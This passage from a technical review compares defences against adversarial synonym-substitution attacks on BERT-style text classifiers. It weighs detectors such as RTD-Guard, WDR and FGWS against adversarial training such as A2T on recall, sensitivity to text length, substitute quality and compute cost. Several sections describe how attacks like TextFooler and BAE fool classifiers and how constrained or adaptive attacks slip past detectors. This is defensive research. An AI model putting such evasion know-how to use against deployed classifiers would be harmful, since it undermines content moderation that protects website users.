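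RTD-Guard never trains on attacks, so every attack is new to it. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, its F1 stayed between 93.0% and 97.1% across four attacks and three datasets, always with BERT as the victim model. RTD-Guard measures a change in the victim model's confidence, and some classifiers are much more confident than others, so a new classifier might well need a new threshold.

### Short texts

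Text length also affects detectors that need no attack data. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues includes perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model GPT-2. The table gives recall for TextFooler attacks on BERT at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Detector | IMDB (median 161 words) | AG News (44 words) | SST-2 (16 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.7% | 75.7% | 31.7% |
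| FGWS | 84.6% | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| RDE | 96.6% | 95.8% | 66.1% |

RDE and FGWS did almost as well on 44-word texts as on 161-word texts, but scored 20 to 30 points lower on SST-2, whose texts are shorter. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the datasets also differ in subject and number of labels. Still, WDR shows the same pattern, transferring well between IMDB and AG News but poorly to Rotten Tomatoes, whose reviews average about 20 words.

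Short texts can still contain enough evidence to detect an attack. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to recognise altered texts from the text alone, without using the victim model's response. Against TextFooler, its F1 was 87.2% on Rotten Tomatoes (which they call MR) and 89.8% on IMDB. But they trained a separate detector for each dataset and attack, so a website would need to train on adversarial versions of its own short texts to get similar results.

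### Adversarial training against unseen attacks

Yoo and Qi trained BERT with their method A2T, which attacks the classifier between rounds of training, and then ran four other attacks directly against the trained model. The table gives attack success rates after ordinary training and after A2T. The first row shows the attack used in training.

| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
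| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T's protection carried over well to new attacks on IMDB but only slightly on the other datasets, apart from PSO on Yelp. With RoBERTa included, A2T lowered the success rate in 30 of 32 combinations of attack, dataset and model, but many of the reductions were only one or two percentage points.

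The source of an attack's replacement words doesn't seem to be the main limit on how well A2T training works against it. On IMDB, the training helped against PWWS and PSO, which use different dictionaries from A2T. It barely affected TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, even though TextFooler takes its words from the same kind of embeddings as A2T. Yoo and Qi strictly limited A2T's changes to keep its texts natural, so TextFooler could probably make more drastic changes than any the classifier had trained on.

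Some of the benefit on IMDB may also come from more varied training data. Yoo and Qi tested SSMBA, which generates extra training texts without attacking the classifier. On IMDB, training with SSMBA protected the classifier at least as well as training with A2T against A2T-MLM, a variant of A2T that neither method had used and that takes its replacements from BERT's predictions. The attack's success rate was 76.6% after ordinary training, 61.7% after training with A2T and 59.6% after training with SSMBA.

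A static test would have made the transfer look far better. The A2T classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had made to fool ordinary BERT, but TextFooler succeeded on 66.0% of reviews when it attacked the A2T classifier directly. Nearly all the detector results above are static, so they aren't directly comparable with those in this table.

Yoo and Qi also tested their classifiers in new domains, but only on unaltered texts. BERT trained on IMDB was 92.1% accurate on Yelp reviews after ordinary training and 92.5% after A2T. A2T raised accuracy in the new domain in six of eight comparisons. The largest change was a drop from 90.6% to 88.5%, for BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on Yelp. A2T therefore does little harm to accuracy on unaltered texts from new domains, but these results don't show whether its resistance to attacks carries over.

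Adversarial training protects only the classifier whose weights it changed. A website that replaces BERT with RoBERTa therefore has to repeat the training, but it may be able to keep its detector.

### Putting both defences through the same change

Chai and colleagues' experiment on PHEME tweets comes closest to a direct comparison, because the attack was new to both systems. However, both systems included adversarial training, so the results can't separate the effects of the two defences. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on natural adversarial samples, also tested both defences against TextFooler, but didn't change the attack, dataset or model.

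Results from separate papers allow a rough comparison of WDR and A2T. Both were tested against BAE, an attack neither was trained on, and both papers cover IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The third row is BAE's success rate against ordinary BERT multiplied by the share of attacks that WDR missed.

| | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| BAE's success, no defence | 60.5% | 52.6% |
| BAE's success after A2T | 46.7% | 51.5% |
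| BAE's undetected success with WDR | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Unaltered texts flagged by WDR | 20–23% | 44–58% |
| Change in clean accuracy with A2T | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |

WDR had trained on IMDB reviews, so on Rotten Tomatoes both the attack and the dataset were new to it, whereas Yoo and Qi trained a separate A2T classifier for each dataset. WDR's recall also comes from static attacks on DistilBERT, while BAE attacked the A2T classifier directly, so the comparison overstates the detector's advantage in stopping attacks, although the gap on IMDB is large. Neither defence would be much use to a website on the short reviews, because A2T stopped almost none of the attacks and WDR would send about half of all ordinary reviews to a moderator.

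### Substitutes that are not synonyms

All of these results depend on the attacks preserving the meaning of the original texts, and *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* found that they often don't. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet but ignores how WordNet groups them by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", so "commend" is a synonym. But PWWS also accepts "urge", which WordNet lists under a different sense, the one used when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

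In the AG News texts examined for the paper, 75.4% of PWWS's replacements matched the wrong sense of the original word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, which usually breaks the grammar. The other sources of candidates are no better by this standard. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in TextFooler's embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong one. When BERT filled a masked position, its top 30 suggestions included an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms.

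The attacks' filters remove only some of the bad candidates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, cosine similarity between word embeddings scored 0.98 at separating true synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at separating true synonyms from synonyms in the wrong sense. The Universal Sentence Encoder rated a sentence with antonyms about as close to the original as one with synonyms.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers identified word senses automatically, which introduces errors, and a word can fit a sentence well without being a WordNet synonym. They didn't ask people to judge the many candidates that fell outside WordNet's categories. Even allowing generously for this, a careful reader would reject many of the replacements.

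### How bad substitutes affect the two defences

Awkward replacements are easier to detect. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, "fraud squad chief" became "hoax battalion leiter", which is both rare and out of place, so detectors that look for either property are more likely to catch it. The PWWS texts in which so many replacements had the wrong sense also come from the benchmark on which RDE and RTD-Guard scored highly. Recall on such texts may be a poor guide to recall against an attacker who chooses words carefully.

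Wang and colleagues used their detector to test how much the attacks depend on unnatural texts. When the attacks also had to evade the detector, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 80.5% to 35.2%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 84.7% to 13.9%. The researchers conclude that language models are more robust than earlier attacks suggested.

The conclusion is plausible, but "natural" here means that the detector did not flag the text, not that people found it normal. The constraint also seems to have hampered the search. On Rotten Tomatoes, the detector missed 27.4% of ordinary BERT-Attack texts, so an attacker could get about 23% past it by submitting those texts, compared with 13.9% for the constrained attack.

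Fluent replacements that change the meaning harm adversarial training more, because the altered text keeps its old label. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" in positive reviews and "bad" to "good" in negative ones, the classifier learns to rely less on both words.

Yoo and Qi's results with A2T-MLM are consistent with this. Training with it lowered clean accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and model, while A2T lowered it in only two. A2T-MLM also lowered accuracy on new domains. BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes was 90.6% accurate on Yelp after ordinary training and 85.3% after A2T-MLM. The variant helped more than A2T against BAE on three of the four datasets, probably because BAE also takes its words from BERT. But on Yelp it raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 55.9% to 67.7%.

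A better classifier can look less robust when an attack changes a text's meaning. On IMDB, when both models had ordinary training, A2T succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against BERT (34.3% vs. 42.9%), but A2T-MLM succeeded more often (81.5% vs. 76.6%). Yoo and Qi suggest that when the meaning has changed, RoBERTa more often gives the text its new, correct label, which the test counts as a successful attack.

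Awkward wording alone does not seem to harm training. Wang and colleagues replaced 30% of the words in each training text with random synonyms, which raised BERT's clean accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 86.4% to 87.1%. When they kept only the altered texts that their detector flagged as abnormal, accuracy rose to 88.3%. A classifier can still learn from an awkward text if it roughly keeps its original meaning, but a wrong label harms training even when the text reads naturally.

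### TF-adj as a test

If detectors depend on clumsy word replacements, their recall should be lower on TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler, than on TextFooler itself. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for both attacks on BERT at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Detector | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 43.9% → 24.6% | 69.5% → 31.4% | 39.8% → 13.9% |
| FGWS | 84.6% → 72.6% | 82.4% → 64.1% | 84.7% → 79.7% |
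| RDE | 96.6% → 98.7% | 95.8% → 92.2% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| WDR | 97.6% → 98.2% | 96.5% → 94.1% | 98.2% → 100% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.5% → 96.3% | 97.5% → 100% | 99.1% → 100% |

Recall fell on every dataset for perplexity and FGWS, which depend on how unusual the wording is. The other three detectors rely on the victim model's response, and their recall changed by less than 4 points in either direction. RTD-Guard also looks for odd words, but only to decide which ones to mask. Clumsy wording therefore can't be the main reason for these three detectors' high scores.

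Some of their success may be due to the kind of text that TF-adj fools the classifier on. Because the attack is so constrained, it probably works mainly on texts that the classifier only just labelled correctly, and a further edit can easily change those labels back. The samples may also be small. Yoo and colleagues left TF-adj out of their SST-2 tests because it had fooled the classifier on only about 80 of 1,700 texts. For RDE on AG News, they report a recall of 98.2%, 6 points higher than Zhu and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

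TF-adj's low success rate matters more for security than the recall. If it fools the classifier on about 5% of short reviews, the undetected success rate can't exceed about 5% even with no detector. But in Chai and colleagues' tests on PHEME tweets, TF-adj fooled undefended BERT more than half the time.

TF-adj's texts aren't fully natural either. Its replacements are often ungrammatical forms of the original verb, because its similarity limits favour other forms of the same word and LanguageTool, its grammar checker, misses most of the errors. When the researchers who examined the synonym attacks put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 AG News texts, LanguageTool found fewer than one error per text. A wrong verb form isn't necessarily a rare word, which may be why FGWS has trouble detecting it, but a careful human attacker wouldn't leave such a visible error.

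## What each defence costs to train and run

The website with the adversarially trained classifier pays for its defence before the first review arrives. The website with the detector pays a little for every review, including the great majority that nobody has altered. For n texts, the extra cost of a defence is

C(n) = P + c × n,

where P is the cost of preparing it and c is the cost it adds to each text. Adversarial training usually has a high P and a c of zero, because the retrained classifier is the same size as the old one. Most detectors have a low P and a c above zero. The detector becomes the more expensive defence once the number of texts passes

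n* = (P of training − P of detector) ÷ c of detector.

Some methods don't follow this pattern. DNE, a form of adversarial training, averages its predictions over 16 versions of each text, so it also takes more computation to run. The residue detector adds almost no computation per text but takes a great deal of preparation.

### Model calls per text

The easiest running cost to count is the number of extra times the classifier must process each text.

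| Defence | Preparation | Extra classifier calls per text |
|---|---|---|
| A2T | Attacks on training texts, then further training | 0 |
| DNE | Gradient searches during training | 15 |
| Residue detector | One adversarial text per training text | 0 |
| RTD-Guard | No training | 1, plus one run of ELECTRA's discriminator |
| FGWS | Word counts and some adversarial texts for tuning | 1 |
| GPS | 2,500 adversarial texts | 20, plus one gradient calculation |
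| RS&V | No training | 25 |
| WDR | 1,500 adversarial texts | One per word |
| VoteTRANS | No training | One per substitute for every word |

Zhu and colleagues give the complexity of WDR as O(L) and that of VoteTRANS as O(L·T), where L is the number of words and T the number of transformations tried per word. The eight-word film review that VoteTRANS struggled with had 39 one-word replacements. At that rate, a 44-word news article would need more than 200 classifier calls, and twice as many with a second classifier voting. Zhu and colleagues count two calls for their own detector, RTD-Guard, but one is the prediction the website would make anyway.

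Operators can reduce some of these numbers. RS&V could work with about ten copies instead of 25. GPS's running time grows in proportion to the number of words it masks, and Tuck and Verma found that it kept over 98% of its performance when it masked five words instead of 50.

### Measured run times

Counting calls to the classifier leaves out all computation done outside it. Zhu and colleagues timed several detectors on 2,444 AG News texts, using one RTX 3090 graphics card.

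| Method | Total time | Multiple of the classifier's own time |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 8.9 s | 1.0 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 4.0 |
| RDE | 63.9 s | 7.2 |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 8.8 |
| Perplexity | 123.1 s | 13.8 |
| GradMask | 168.3 s | 18.9 |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 43.2 |

WDR takes 43 times as long as the classifier alone, which is consistent with the number of calls it makes for articles with a median length of 44 words. FGWS takes almost nine times as long as the classifier alone despite making only one extra call, presumably because it has to look up synonyms. GradMask also runs the classifier only twice, but calculating gradients is slow.

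RTD-Guard's total time is four times the classifier's own, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as "only marginally above" it. The difference is only about 11 milliseconds per article. Checking a million articles would take about three extra hours on the same card with RTD-Guard and 43 hours with WDR. Using the smallest version of ELECTRA, which has 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, only reduces RTD-Guard's total from 35.3 to 28.8 seconds. It also catches noticeably fewer BAE attacks, so the time saved is hardly worth it.

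Run times from different papers are even harder to compare than detection scores. *TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind *TextShield*) reports that FGWS takes 3.9 seconds per text and needs 78 GB of storage for a table of word similarities. Zhu and colleagues' total works out at 0.03 seconds per text, about 120 times faster. Longer texts can't explain a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from how each team programmed the method.

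TextDefense itself shows how much sampling can save. Like WDR, it removes words one at a time and records the change sᵢ in the classifier's confidence. It then calculates

H = −Σᵢ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|,

which is high when many words affect the label, and flags the text if H exceeds a threshold. Testing every word of an Amazon product review took 223 milliseconds. Testing ten random words took 27 milliseconds, and testing two took 7. The AUC for TextFooler attacks fell only from 0.975 with all words to 0.965 with ten and 0.944 with two. Even with two words, though, the classifier has to run three times instead of once.

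Tuck and Verma report times of 51 to 86 seconds for the sharpness detector, 111 to 233 seconds for TextShield, and 28 to 249 seconds for GPS, depending on its settings. They write in their appendix that TextShield takes five to ten times as long as GPS, which is hard to reconcile with these ranges because TextShield's shortest time is only about four times GPS's shortest.

### The cost of preparation

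Yoo and Qi timed the attack that A2T runs between rounds of training. It took 5,988 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about six seconds each, compared with 17,268 seconds for TextFooler. These times exclude the rest of training. With 20,000 training reviews, A2T's target is 4,000 adversarial texts in each of three epochs. At these rates, 12,000 attacks would take roughly 20 hours, or 58 hours with TextFooler. The attacks should take less time during training, when Yoo and Qi limit each one to 200 queries, a tenth of the evaluation budget. Failed attacks add time because more reviews must be tried to reach the target.

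Methods that perturb embeddings do not search for real words, but they add steps to training. Each step runs the network forwards and backwards, which takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes (a forward pass is one ordinary run of the classifier on one text). An ordinary epoch on 20,000 reviews, with one step per text, therefore takes the equivalent of about 60,000 forward passes. With 30 steps per text, the number at which FreeLB++'s accuracy under attack peaked, an epoch would take about 1.8 million.

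Detectors can also take a lot of computation to prepare. Fitting the residue detector's 769 parameters is easy, but attacking every training text means 25,000 attacks for IMDB, 120,000 for AG News and 560,000 for DBpedia. Raina and Gales acknowledge the greater computation as a limitation. PWWS, the attack they used, normally makes one query per word to rank the words before trying any synonyms. For the 25,000 IMDB reviews, which have a median length of 161 words, the ranking alone takes about four million forward passes.

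GPS needs far fewer adversarial texts, but some attacks take a long time to generate even those. BERT-Attack considers up to 48 substitutes for each piece of a word, so a word that BERT splits into four pieces can have 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, combinations. Tuck and Verma found this too slow and switched to a version that swaps whole words.

### When the detector overtakes adversarial training

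The following illustration uses A2T's settings on IMDB and assumes that each of the 12,000 adversarial texts takes the full 200 queries.

| Part of adversarial training | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Attack queries: 12,000 × 200 | 2,400,000 |
| Gradients for ranking words: 12,000 × 3 | 36,000 |
| Three epochs on 24,000 texts: 72,000 × 3 | 216,000 |
| Total | 2,652,000, or about 2.7 million |

Suppose a detector needs no preparation and adds 25 forward passes to each text, as RS&V does. It would reach adversarial training's 2.7 million passes after 108,000 texts, or in 11 days on a website that receives 10,000 reviews a day. If it added only two passes per text, it would take 1.35 million texts, or about four and a half months on the same website.

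| Detector | Extra passes per text | Texts before it costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra passes | 2 | 1,350,000 |
| RTD-Guard, from its measured time | 3.0 | 910,000 |
| RS&V | 25 | 108,000 |
| WDR on a 44-word text | 44 | 61,000 |
| WDR on a 161-word text | 161 | 17,000 |

The figure of 2.7 million is probably too low for IMDB. At the end of training, A2T succeeded on only 12.7% of test reviews. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would produce about 2,500 adversarial texts, short of the 4,000 target. If every round attacked the whole training set and used every query, the total would exceed 12 million passes, and each number in the last column would be more than four times as high.

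Counting forward passes also leaves out some of the attack's computation. A2T runs a grammatical tagger and a second network, DistilBERT, to check that its replacements keep the meaning. Twenty hours of attacks equals the time RTD-Guard adds to about 6.7 million news articles, compared with 910,000 when counting forward passes. The comparison is rough because the reviews are longer than the articles and the two teams may have used different hardware.

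A larger training set raises the break-even point. SNLI has 550,000 training texts, so the same arithmetic gives about 73 million passes for adversarial training, and a detector that adds 25 passes per text would not exceed that total until it had checked 2.9 million texts. But a website that retrains its classifier every month has to repeat the adversarial training each time, so its break-even point is a number of texts per month.

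Attackers can also increase the amount of computation a detector uses. TextFooler makes an average of 1,134 queries for a review of about 215 words. If the website runs RS&V on every query, one attempted attack causes more than 29,000 forward passes, compared with 1,134 for an adversarially trained classifier. Limiting queries per user would reduce this computation and also make the attack harder.

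### Access to the model

Some websites rent a classifier from another company through an API, an interface that returns answers without giving access to the model itself. They can't change its weights, so adversarial training is impossible unless the provider offers it. If the API returns confidence scores, they can still add a detector such as RTD-Guard, FGWS, WDR or RS&V. If it returns only a label, VoteTRANS still works, but most of the others would need changes. RDE and the residue detector won't work because they need the classifier's internal vectors. Tuck and Verma suggest that GPS could get its word rankings from a substitute model, but it would still need the rented classifier's vectors to measure how far each mask moves the text's vector.

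Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense with three online sentiment classifiers, and its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 depending on the service and the attack. The services responded too slowly to attack directly, so the researchers used adversarial texts made against another model. The same delay would slow a detector that makes many calls, and the provider may charge for each call. If so, RTD-Guard would double the bill for a 44-word article, RS&V would multiply it by 26, and WDR would multiply it by 45.

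For very large classifiers, Shen and colleagues recommend running the detector on a small substitute model. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they used substitute models to make adversarial texts for attacking the real classifier, but still ran TextDefense on the real classifier. A text that fools a large model may not fool a small one, so a detector that relies on the small model's responses may miss it.

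### Responding to a new attack

When a new attack appears, the owner of an adversarially trained classifier has to generate new adversarial texts, repeat the training and check that the new version still handles ordinary texts well. Every user then gets the new classifier. With a trained detector such as WDR or GPS, the owner also needs examples of the attack, but only has to retrain a small model. The GPS detector has about 257,000 parameters, while BERT has 110 million. Retraining the detector doesn't change the classifier's answers.

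Detectors that use only a threshold are even easier to update. Shen and colleagues set TextDefense's threshold with adversarial texts from seven different attacks, and the best value was almost always between 0.04 and 0.06. Using 50 adversarial texts gave about the same threshold as using 500. RTD-Guard never trains on attacks, so it needs no update, but if it misses the new attack, its operator can do little except lower the threshold or retrain ELECTRA's discriminator.

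### Moderators' time

If people check the flagged texts, their wages can easily exceed the cost of computing. In the earlier example, with a 5% false alarm rate and attacks on 1% of texts, the detector raises 587 alarms per 10,000 texts. Moderators would need about 490 hours to check the alarms from a million texts, assuming 30 seconds per alarm. RTD-Guard's extra computing for a million news articles takes about three hours on one graphics card. For a website with human review, a small reduction in false alarms is therefore worth much more than a faster detector.

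Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense against attackers who tried to evade it. Raising its threshold from 0.04 to 0.07 lowered the false alarm rate from 17% to 9%, which would save nearly seven hours of checking for every 10,000 unaltered texts at the same speed. But it also raised TextFooler's success rate from 11.0% to 36.7%, compared with 82.9% without a defence.

Software can also clear some alarms before they reach a moderator. *Alert-ME* (2023) replaces suspicious words in a flagged text and runs its detector on the result. If the detector does not flag the new version and the classifier gives it a different label, the system accepts the change without human review. If the replacements make the text look more adversarial, the system sends it to a person to verify.

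An adversarially trained classifier produces no alarms to check, but it can be less accurate on ordinary texts, usually by a small amount, and its wrong labels lead to complaints.

### Costs missing from published comparisons

Papers on detectors often argue against adversarial training because it takes so much computation, but they seldom measure how much. Zhu and colleagues call detection a "lightweight" alternative that avoids the heavy computation of robust training, but they time only detectors. Their timings also exclude the work of generating the adversarial texts that WDR needs for training. Yoo and Qi compare attack times but don't give a total for the whole training run.

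The *TextDefense* paper comes closer to a full comparison because it tests its detector against two forms of adversarial training. TextFooler succeeded on 59.5% of texts with TextDefense, 82.9% with DNE and 86.6% with A2T. The detector's figure is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 30.8% for what should be the same threshold. The paper also lists run time and storage for four detectors, but not for A2T or DNE. A fair account would include training but no extra work per text for A2T, both training and the processing of 16 versions of each text for DNE, and, for TextDefense, its calls and the checking of the 11% of unaltered texts that it flags at this threshold.

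Researchers may also leave a slow detector out of adaptive tests, because it has to run on every query. Wang and colleagues ran static tests on DISP, a detector that uses additional networks to find and restore altered words, but left it out of their adaptive test because it would have taken too much computation.
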